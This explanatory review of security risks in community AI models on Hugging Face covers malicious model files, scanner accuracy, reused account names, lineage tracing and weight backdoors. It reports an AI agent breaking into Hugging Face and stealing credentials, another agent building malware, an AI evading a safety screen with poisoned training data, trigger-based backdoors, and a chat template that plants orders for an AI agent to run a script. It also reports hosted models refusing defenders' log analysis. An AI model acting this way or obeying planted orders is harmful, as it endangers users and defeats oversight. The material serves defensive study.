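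Security workers have a strong recent example of harmful refusals. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and reached several internal systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its models had been involved.

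Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

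But GLM-5.2 was an official release, and Hugging Face doesn't report removing any of its refusals. The incident is therefore a good argument for having a capable open model ready and for commercial providers to find better ways of recognising defenders, but it is weak evidence that defenders need uncensored derivatives. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 may have been unusually permissive for an official model, since *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's CAISI, called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

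Defenders of uncensored models also point out that a determined criminal can remove the safeguards without their help. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. The automated tool has made that difference smaller for anyone comfortable with a command line, but the difference remains important for people who can only install a ready-made copy. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make this kind of alteration possible, feels "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the altered models.

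Most of the strongest reasons for altering a model call for only a narrow change, but the alterations are usually broad. A horror writer, for example, needs a model that will describe a murder convincingly, but not one that will write working malware. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered more requests than the others in all 11 categories of harm, including fraud and child abuse. More selective changes seem possible, since the Llama coding fine-tune in Han and Takahashi's audit improved far more on needless refusals than it worsened on safety.

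## Security reports on malicious files and hidden behaviour

People who download a hobbyist's model face two dangers besides weakened refusals. The file may run harmful code on their computer, for instance to steal passwords. The file may also be harmless as software but contain a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. When security companies report a "backdoored" model, they often mean that the file runs code that lets an attacker into the computer.

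### How a model file can run code

Many older models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving almost any object, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding one. Those instructions can include running a function, so just opening the file can start a program. A model's weights are only tables of numbers and don't need this flexibility.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, has no place for executable code. The file starts with a header that gives the name, size and precision of each table, and the rest is the numbers themselves, which the software copies into memory. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the standard loader rejects a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly, so there is no spare room for a hidden program.

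*PickleBall* (2025), which for about two years tracked repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, reports that uploaders often keep a copy in the older pickle format after converting a model to safetensors.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository can also include Python files that define an unusual model, and these run if the user allows it. Flaws in the loading software can also let malicious code run. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found serious flaws in model software from NVIDIA and Salesforce, and both companies have fixed them. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

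### What scans of the hub have found

According to The Next Web (2026), the security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs separately found malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100. Later scans produced much larger numbers, but most of these are counts of warnings.

Protect AI sells a scanner that also checks models on Hugging Face. By 1 April 2025 the scanner had covered 1.41 million repositories, and the company's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. Protect AI flags any model that can run code, whatever the code is for, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious.

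JFrog (2025) examined the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and found that more than 96% were false alarms. Scanners had also marked over 28,000 models "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it benefits if other companies' warnings look useless. But Ali and Case (2026), who have no scanner to sell, got a similar result in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran four static scanners, which search a file for suspicious code without running it, on 10,000 recent models. The scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed only eight of those as malicious.

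Ali and Case also built a free tool, ModelShield, which loads each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They ran it on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs over six weeks in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 scanned from that hub. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models from Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

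| Scan | Models checked | Warnings | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | Not stated |
| Ali and Case, static scanners, 2026 | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |
| Ali and Case, ModelShield, March–May 2026 | 105,000 | – | 41 |
| Ali and Case, ModelShield, to August 2026 | 224,164 | – | 105 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | – | 5 |

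Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 malicious models they found as real-world malware, or about one in 82,000 of the Hugging Face models they scanned. Many of the others may be security researchers' experiments. Ali and Case also tested their tool on an older collection of 84 malicious files. Of these, 16 only printed text, and others created files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt".

The rate of real attacks is probably somewhat higher, particularly for people who run models at home. ModelShield ran on Linux, so it couldn't catch Windows-only attacks. It also didn't support GGUF, so it couldn't check most quantized copies.

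### Attacks on home users

Düzgün's scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The models had 2,428 downloads in total.

One attacker had uploaded two uncensored models that contained a hidden Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. The program was in a part of the file that model software ignores, so it didn't affect how the models worked. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed the models' chat templates so that each answer would begin with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program.

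The title of Düzgün's article counts every download as a victim, but probably far fewer computers were infected. Anyone who downloaded either model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the new template, and later users would still have had to run the command. Düzgün also makes a free scanner for GGUF files and promotes it in the article. The case still matters for hobbyist models because the attacker seems to have chosen uncensored, compressed models to reach people who run them at home.

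Most of the other attacks reported in 2026 used fake models rather than working fine-tunes. One of the four real cases in Ali and Case's scans looked like a small Qwen2 model, but its weights file was 10.2 kB instead of about 300 MB. It gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. A Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), describes fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, including one of the most popular, which contained no neural network.

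Attackers have also begun to automate this work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a JFrog investigation of an AI agent that published a fake Llama fine-tune to steal passwords and access keys. The agent first tested the model on its own machine, which leaked its operator's keys. Five hours later it uploaded a second fake, with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

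Download and like counts are a poor guide to whether a model is genuine. Claw Times reports on a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The security company HiddenLayer found that automated accounts had probably given most of the likes and that someone may have inflated the download count. Another of Ali and Case's four real cases had 126 downloads within an hour of upload, which suggests that many of them were automated.

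### Reused account names

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. Software usually fetches a model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), an investigation for Palo Alto Networks, found that at the time anyone could register an account name on Hugging Face after its owner had deleted the account.

If the original models were deleted with the account, programs that use them stop working, so somebody will probably notice. The risk is harder to see when the owner first moved the models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old account name to the new one and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the programs fetch the attacker's model without any error.

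Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. Both still listed some models from accounts that no longer existed. On each service, the researchers took over one of these account names, deployed a replacement model containing harmful code and gained access to the machine that ran it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of projects on GitHub that refer to names anyone could claim.

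Palo Alto sells security assessments, and the article advertises them. The two demonstrations are still good evidence, because they worked on real services. The thousands of projects are exposed to the method, but the researchers don't report any criminal use of it. Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared.

A hobbyist adapter needs its parent model, which its configuration file identifies by name. If the account hosting the parent disappears, a stranger could supply a different model under that name. A user can avoid this by requesting an exact version of the parent by its identifier, or by keeping a copy.

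A simpler trick is to register a name that looks official. Protect AI found an account called "facebook-llama" that had nothing to do with Meta.

### How well scanners work

Ali and Case compared several scanners on the older collection, which has 252 harmless files as well as the 84 malicious ones. They then ran the scanners on the 41 malicious models from spring 2026.

| Scanner | Caught, of 84 malicious files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of 41 models from 2026 |
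|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its built-in checks, caught 94% of the older files but only 56% of the newer models. A drop is unsurprising, because attackers can test a file against the public scanners before they upload it. However, the 41 newer models are the ones that ModelShield had found, which guarantees ModelShield a perfect score and may make the other scanners look worse than they are.

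ModelShield's low score on the older files also depends partly on how "malicious" is defined. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful. Most of the others failed to run properly, some because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. A static scanner can flag such files, but only by also flagging many harmless ones, so the two approaches work best together. ModelShield had caught five of the eight malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed among their 10,000.

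Scanning every new upload this way seems practical. Not counting download time, ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy could check about 4,900 models a day, more than twice the hub's daily growth in 2026. For now, a warning label on the hub is weak evidence of an attack, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that some malicious models have no label.

### Backdoors in the weights

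None of these scanners can find a backdoor in a model's weights, because they look for code, and the hidden behaviour is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model has learned. Benchmarks miss it because their questions don't contain the trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created a harmless example of hidden behaviour in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B so that it replied in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned the name Michael, but never to questions with other names or no name. A test of maths, general knowledge or refusals would have found nothing unusual unless it happened to include the name Michael.

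The training data contained no German. It included 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3 that had been told to answer only in German, and every request for these lists mentioned Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. The backdoor appeared only when the researchers added clean lists, which an ordinary copy of Qwen3 had written for requests that didn't mention Michael. The backdoor grew stronger as they added more clean lists, up to 100,000. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

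In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing in them indicates which one goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model mostly links German to the task of listing numbers, and that this link doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference. A simple statistical model they built reproduces the general pattern, but they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

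The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, but it was smaller. The team trained the same model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. With a normal system prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

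The experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers constructed themselves. The effects also depended on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca produced no backdoor. In the cheating experiment, Alpaca raised the misaligned share only to 9.7%, and school maths problems didn't raise it.

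### Why public datasets are a risk

Hobbyists often combine a downloaded dataset with similar material of their own, which makes this possible. Suppose Ines finds a collection of ghost stories on the hub. She first trains a trial model on it and sees nothing wrong. She then adds her own stories and trains the model she will upload. If the collection was poisoned, the second model could have a backdoor that the first did not, and her trial would have given her false confidence.

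This would still require deliberate poisoning of the collection or a rare accident, and the poisoned rows would need some feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names from their data, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings. They suggest that makers could remove or standardise anything that identifies a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets, but nobody has yet tested this as a defence.

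Reading only part of the training data is an unreliable check because some harmful rows affect the model much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%. Someone could read several hundred rows and miss the most influential ones.

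Automatic screening can fail too. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic described a stress test in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and they let it test its attempts against the screen. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Few people who poison a public dataset would get such good feedback from the screen. But many hobbyists train on fiction and role-play, and a screen strict enough to reject every disturbing story would leave Ines with very little horror fiction.

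A poisoned dataset could also affect people who have never seen it. Most makers don't name their training data, so someone who builds on Ines's model would have no way to learn that it was trained on the ghost stories.

### Whether backdoors survive later changes

Further fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier research in which extra training on harmless data stopped a model from misbehaving on ordinary questions, but the misbehaviour returned when a question resembled the original harmful data. A maker who tested such a model with ordinary questions would think the extra training had fixed it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic likewise found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that planted behaviour could survive standard safety training. Some backdoors are less durable. When Clarke and colleagues used full fine-tuning on a small Gemma model, the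 German answers appeared but later vanished in most training runs.

Some backdoors also survive merging, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* reports, though averaging with unrelated models shrinks the changes behind them.

Compressing a model through quantization is unlikely to remove a backdoor, since the compressed copy stays close to the original, and it can even bring out hidden behaviour. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a model can behave normally at full precision but harmfully once a user compresses it. A safety test on the full model may therefore miss a problem in the compressed copy that most home users run.

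### Demonstrations and known cases

There is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a community model's weights harming users, though researchers have planted many backdoors in laboratory models. The closest known example comes from the second attacker in Düzgün's scan, who put a hidden trigger in the chat template of a model on the public hub. If a user's message contains a certain phrase, the template adds a false order telling an AI agent with access to the user's computer to download and run a script. Because this behaviour is in the template and not the weights, replacing the template would remove it.

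Backdoors in the weights of hobbyist fine-tunes may be rare because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants passwords can use a malicious file, which works as soon as a victim opens it. A backdoor in the weights is useful to an attacker only if people go on to use the model for something valuable, such as writing code for a company or controlling an agent, and most hobbyist fine-tunes have very few users.

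The lack of reported cases of hidden behaviour is weak evidence that none exist. The large scans looked for harmful code and hidden instructions but didn't test how the models behaved. A victim might also see only one strange answer and blame a bad fine-tune. A widespread attack with obvious effects would probably have been discovered by now, but one aimed at a few users might not have been.

### Detecting hidden behaviour

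*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on detection. It tested the audit that Anthropic carries out on its own models before release. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones.

That is only five models, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A backdoor is hidden by design, and the auditor doesn't know its trigger. Few hobbyists could carry out an audit like Anthropic's.

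An auditor may sometimes detect hidden behaviour without the exact trigger. In the cheating experiment, a system prompt that resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, versus 5.0% for the untrained model. Other names did not reveal the German backdoor, because the model answered in the expected language for every name the researchers tried except Michael.

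## Comparison with research on open-source software

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Researchers have studied its quality for more than 20 years, and a model hub resembles the sites they studied. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) note in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that each model on Hugging Face has a repository with a tab for discussions and proposed edits, much like a project on GitHub. The hub has many of the same problems as open-source software, but some of the remedies depend on things models lack, such as code that a person can read.

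### Whether many readers find more faults

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read and use a program, someone will soon notice each fault and someone will know how to fix it. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) reports that supporters of open models use the same argument to claim that openness makes models safer.

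Studies of software give the claim only partial support. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) examined the Linux kernel in a commercial release and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security vulnerability as files changed by fewer. The extra developers didn't prevent these vulnerabilities, but they may not have caused them, because complicated files attract more changes.

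Careful review seems to help more than the number of people involved. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three large projects and estimated that components whose changes got little discussion from reviewers had up to five additional faults after release. Public code can also go unread. The Heartbleed flaw remained in OpenSSL, which protects much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

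A model is harder to review than source code. A programmer can point to the line that causes a fault, but none of a model's eight billion weights has a meaning on its own that a reviewer could check. People mostly find a model's faults by noticing bad answers as they use it, so thousands of users can miss a fault that appears only in unusual conversations.

Most models also have no visible reviewers. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of 1,122,334 models had any comment or proposed edit. Those models had about three comments or edits each, from an average of two people. On popular models, people discuss getting access to the model or running it more often than they report faults. Of the 662 threads that *When Models Meet Users* sampled, 137 concerned access or licences, 121 concerned running the model, and 36 reported bugs or abnormal behaviour. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024)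 warn in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are no "panacea" for accountability.

Software projects often include tests, which are small programs that check whether each part still gives the right result. Developers can run them after every change. Few models come with anything similar, and a score on a model card doesn't give the next maker a test to rerun. If Ines's parent model came with a few hundred harmful requests, some maths questions and the parent's results, she could run the whole set on her horror model in an evening.

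### Lone makers and abandoned projects

Many important software projects depend on one or two people. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many developers would have to leave a project before it was in serious trouble. For 65% of the 133 popular GitHub projects studied, the number was one or two. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 16% had lost their core developers, and that new core developers had rescued 41% of those.

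Models usually have one author. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), which covers about 380,000 models, reports a median of one author per model and a mean of 1.18. Osborne and colleagues mapped collaboration on model repositories and found that 89% of developers had no collaborators there.

Most makers do little after uploading a model. The 2023 study put 83.5% of models in a low-maintenance group, which averaged three commits (saved sets of changes) per model. Across all models, the median gap between commits was 27 minutes, so a typical maker uploads the files in one sitting.

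Only about 2.5% of the 2.76 million commits corrected an error, and one of the study's examples of a correction is a fixed typo. A program classified the commits by their messages, and it may have missed some repairs because many messages are as vague as "update pytorch_model.bin". Even so, there is little evidence that makers routinely go back to fix a model's behaviour.

People also stop discussing models quickly. Choksi and colleagues report that activity on a model's page lasts 43.49 days on average, which Hugging Face rounds to six weeks of "engagement". The figure covers comments and proposed edits, including those by bots, and doesn't show how long people use a model. It may also be too low, because about 15 times as many models came out in the last three months of the study as in the first three, and the newest had little time to build a long history.

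The drop in interest is clearer among models with at least 100 days of activity. Comments on these fell steeply in the first 50 days and then stayed low, and the largest communities declined most. Users often moved on to the next release. Choksi and colleagues compare this to an open-source community splitting off into a new project every 50 days.

In one respect, abandonment does less harm to a model than to a program. An old program may contain flaws that attackers have since learned to exploit, while a model keeps giving the same kinds of answers because its weights don't change. But the software used to run models changes, and some of the older fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues tried to test no longer ran. And if someone discovers a dangerous fault a year after a model is abandoned, there may be nobody to repair it.

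### Names and versions

Software developers commonly number their releases in three parts, such as 2.4.1. In this system, called semantic versioning, a change in the first number means that the release may break programs that use it, a change in the second means that it adds features, and a change in the third means that it fixes faults. A developer can therefore accept small fixes automatically while holding back larger changes.

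Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face has no official equivalent of the semantic versioning used in open-source software. They found 148 naming practices among 52,227 language models. In about 41% of cases where a maker had changed the weights, neither the model's name nor its documentation reflected the change. Downloading a model under the same name in different months can therefore give different weights.

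Where version numbers exist, they are little help in working out what changed. New major versions had an average of 31 changes and new minor versions had 10, but the researchers found no significant difference in the kinds of change. "Version 2" of a fine-tune may mean new training data, a new parent model or a few adjusted settings.

The hub keeps a history of every repository, and makers can attach a permanent label such as "v1.0" to any point in it. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) found that in November 2023 only about 550 of 380,000 models, or 0.14%, had such labels. About 130 of those had at least five labels that marked real releases. Many makers instead publish each version in a separate repository.

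Poor versioning also weakens safety tests. A refusal rate applies to one set of weights, and if the maker later replaces the file under the same name, readers may rely on a result that no longer holds. Testers can avoid this by reporting the commit identifier.

### How faults spread

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. A package lists the others it needs, called its dependencies, and an installer fetches them all. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and that up to 40% of packages relied on code with at least one publicly known vulnerability.

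The 2024 attack on xz Utils combined this problem with reliance on a lone maintainer. For years, one volunteer had maintained xz, a compression program used across Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the volunteer's trust, became a co-maintainer and hid a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor could have let an attacker take control of servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer and traced the delay to xz. Linux distributors withdrew the two versions before they reached most stable systems.

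Both sides of the argument about Raymond's claim can cite this case. The many people who could have read the files missed the backdoor, and Freund, an engineer, found it while investigating something else. But he could trace the problem to its source because the scripts and code were open to inspection, and distributors could act quickly because they knew which versions they had shipped. A backdoor in a model's weights would leave no suspicious line of code, and it would not necessarily slow the model down.

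Faults also spread differently among models than among programs. A program normally refers to its dependencies, while a fine-tune contains a changed copy of its parent. If the parent's weights are W and fine-tuning changes them by Δ, the new model's weights are W + Δ. If the laboratory later corrects the parent to W + c, the fine-tune's weights are still W + Δ, without the correction, even if it inherited the fault.

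Adapters are an exception, because they load their parent separately. If the laboratory replaces the parent's weights under the same name, a user who downloads both files again will run W + c + BA, where BA is the adapter's change. The user gets the correction, c, automatically, but the maker trained the adapter to work with W, so the combination could behave in ways nobody has tested. A user who has pinned the parent to one version, which protects against malicious replacements, won't get the correction.

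*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure inherited weaknesses. The researchers studied models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, rather than chatbots. They chose 20 models and 10 chains of parent and fine-tune from a pool of 45,688 models. They made small changes to texts, such as replacing a word, to see whether a model would misclassify them.

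The attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, and 71.3% of the altered texts that fooled a parent model also fooled its fine-tune. Fine-tuning made models based on BERT, the most common design, easier to fool, but made those based on another design, Electra, harder to fool. A text that fools one classifier will often fool an unrelated one too, so the 71.3% alone doesn't show how much of the weakness came from the parent. Comparing it with the rate for unrelated models trained on the same task would show this.

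Research has since shifted towards chatbots, and the later evidence suggests that fine-tunes inherit some of a parent model's traits more reliably than others. Inflated test scores and some backdoors seem to pass from parent to fine-tune, while refusals often weaken. A parent's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that its descendants are safe, but a known fault in the parent is a good reason to test them.

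### Parent tags as a dependency list

To find out which models a fault may have reached, people need to know which models descend from which. In software, much of this information is in the dependency list, which is usually accurate because the program won't install properly without it. On a model hub, the nearest equivalent is the parent tag, but the model runs the same if the uploader leaves it blank.

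*TensorDex* (2026), which describes a storage system for models, examined all 2,751,212 models on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no lineage information. The share was lower among popular models, but it was still 54.3% for the most-downloaded fifth. Among models below the 40th percentile for downloads, it was consistently above 88%.

Some of these models are originals with no parent model to list, so the share of derivatives with missing tags is lower than 74.2% by an unknown amount. Ritch's small audit showed that existing tags aren't always reliable either. *TensorDex* notes that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misrepresent a model's lineage.

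Makers sometimes name the parent in the text of the card instead. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT to find these names for models with an empty parent field. When they checked 100 of its answers by hand, 97 were correct. Reading the cards recovers some missing links with little effort, but it doesn't help when the maker wrote nothing or was wrong about the model's origin.

### Inferring ancestry from the files

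Researchers can also look for evidence of ancestry in a model's files or answers. Three works from 2026 address different questions: how a maker altered a model, whether two models are related, and which of the two came first.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) use configuration files and hub tags to fill in missing information about models. A configuration file describes a model's structure, and common software needs it to load the model. Makers tend to add or remove particular settings when they alter a model. For example, a compressed copy may gain settings for quantization. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of these settings and on the tags, then applied them to a collection of 317,133 models.

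The method identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time and its intended task 91.3% of the time. It also filled in missing licences and methods of alteration, which raised the number of family lines with a known method at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. However, the parent links in those lines were already on record, so the method mostly adds information about how models were made. It gives an answer for every model, even when the evidence is weak, so some of the new entries will be wrong.

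Ritch's program, Spanner, can find related models even when nobody has recorded the relationship. It converts the layers of two models into a common form, based on the word fragments that both models recognise, and measures the angle between them. The angle is zero for identical models and close to 1.57 radians, a right angle, for unrelated ones. In one set of tests, the median angle between a fine-tune and its parent was 0.14 radians. The angle between a 4-bit copy and its original was 0.26.

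Spanner detected 98.8% of 83 known parent–child pairs at a setting that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs. PhyloLM, an older method that compares models' answers, detected 66.3%. Spanner missed only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the smaller model by cutting parts out of the larger one, then training it at length to imitate larger models, which left too little of the original weights to recognise.

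Comparing answers is still useful because Spanner can't detect a model trained on another model's output. Such a model may have copied its teacher's faults without sharing any of its weights. This approach can also be accurate. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that found 146 of 160 derived models, with one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Neither Spanner nor a simple comparison of answers can distinguish a parent from its child, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose the parent is a point on a map, with one fine-tune a kilometre to the east and another a kilometre to the north. From the parent, the two fine-tunes are 90 degrees apart. From the eastern fine-tune, the parent is due west and the other fine-tune is north-west,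 only 45 degrees apart. The model from which the other two lie in the most different directions is therefore probably the parent.

The same reasoning works in billions of dimensions because separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Across 176 language models from 16 families, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and 99.4% with every available witness. The method tends to fail when the two fine-tunes changed in similar directions, or when the child changed much less than the witness. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the hub's records, so errors in those records could slightly distort the results.

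The method also assumes that someone has already identified the family. It is less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with 82.4% accuracy when both kinds of pair are weighted equally. Most of the tests involved direct children of an official release. The researchers correctly ordered all five of their own three-step chains, but hobbyist lineages can be far longer and messier.

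Merges cause the most trouble for all these approaches, since a merge has at least two parents and most family-tree methods allow only one.

| | Semantic fingerprinting | Spanner | Witness Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Configuration settings and tags | Weights | Weights of three related models |
| Finds unrecorded relatives | No | Yes | No, needs a known family |
| Tells parent from child | No, uses recorded links | No | Yes |
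| What it can reveal about a merge | That a model is probably a merge | That it is close to certain models | That it descends from the family's root |

An equal merge of two Qwen models was about 0.14 from each parent by Spanner's measure. That is also the typical distance between a fine-tune and its parent, so one such measurement can't show whether a model is a merge. Merges made with DARE were 0.77 to 0.81 from their parents. With one witness, Witness Overlap placed merges below the family's original model at least about 96% of the time, but it doesn't identify their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can identify the parents if they are on its list of candidates.

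Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would take about 17 hours and $30 of rented computing, not counting download time. Deliberate deception could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Ritch didn't test Spanner against someone trying to hide a model's origin, and Li and colleagues say their validation doesn't cover tampering.

### When a popular parent has a fault

Suppose a laboratory discovers that its popular 8B instruct model recommends ten times the safe dose of a common children's medicine when asked in Spanish. Hobbyists have already made 1,000 derivatives of the model, including Ines's horror narrator and several health chatbots. The laboratory trains a corrected version in a week, but it is much less able to reach people using the original or its derivatives than a software developer with a faulty package would be to reach its users.

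| Task | On a software registry | On a model hub today |
|---|---|---|
| Warn people | Publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, which tools can match against a project's dependencies | Edit the model card and post on the discussion page |
| Find what is affected | Search the dependency lists | Search the parent tags, then look for untagged relatives |
| Send out the repair | Release a patch, which many projects accept at their next update | Upload new weights, which reach new downloads and some adapters |
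| Withdraw the faulty version | Mark it so that installers warn users or avoid it | Remove or replace the files, leaving other people's copies in place |
| Check the result | Rerun each project's tests | Write a test for the fault and run it on every derivative |

If half of the 1,000 derivatives have a correct parent tag, the laboratory can find 500 of them easily. If those are about as well maintained as the models in the 2023 study, roughly 80 will be in the high-maintenance group. The number of repairs could be higher, because makers who fill in tags may also be more conscientious, but hundreds of copies would probably keep the fault.

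Even with a registry, developers may not fix the problems they are warned about. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research in which Java developers largely ignored warnings about outdated code and never updated most of their uses of it. Still, people can at least learn of a problem through a registry, while someone using Ines's model might never learn that its parent had a fault.

A maker who does hear about the fault may not need to repeat the training. If c is the difference between the laboratory's corrected weights and its old ones, Ines could add c to her own model to get W + Δ + c. People use the same arithmetic for merging, and as in merging, c and Δ may interfere with each other. She would need to test the new model's answers about medicine doses and check that it can still write horror stories. People who publish quantized copies have an easier job, since they can quantize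 the corrected model again.

Two software projects that include the same version of a faulty package contain the same faulty code, although one may never run it. Fine-tuning a faulty model, by contrast, could remove the fault by chance or make it worse. Some derivatives may therefore not need repairing, and a list of a model's descendants only shows which ones to test.

### Models as end points

There is a good argument that all this matters less for models than for software. Developers build software out of packages, so a fault in a small package can affect thousands of others. Most fine-tunes are finished products that people talk to. If Ines's model has a fault but nobody builds on it, the fault harms only her users, and there are no descendants to record.

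The available figures mostly support this. Long lines of descent were uncommon in Laufer and colleagues' map of the hub. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues studied 52,227 language models, which came from 299 base models. Longpre and colleagues attribute 7% of downloads to models altered two or more times, but their breakdown of second-round methods adds up to 16%, so the 7% may cover only longer chains. Either way, most downloads are of models close to an original release.

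Missing tags make the trees look shallower than they are, since a fine-tune of an unlabelled fine-tune may appear to have no ancestors. Merges are another exception, because the successful ones often descend from many earlier merges. A model with no descendants on the hub can still be used in other software. Developers have built applications on uncensored models, for example, and a fault in one of those models could affect every application that runs it.

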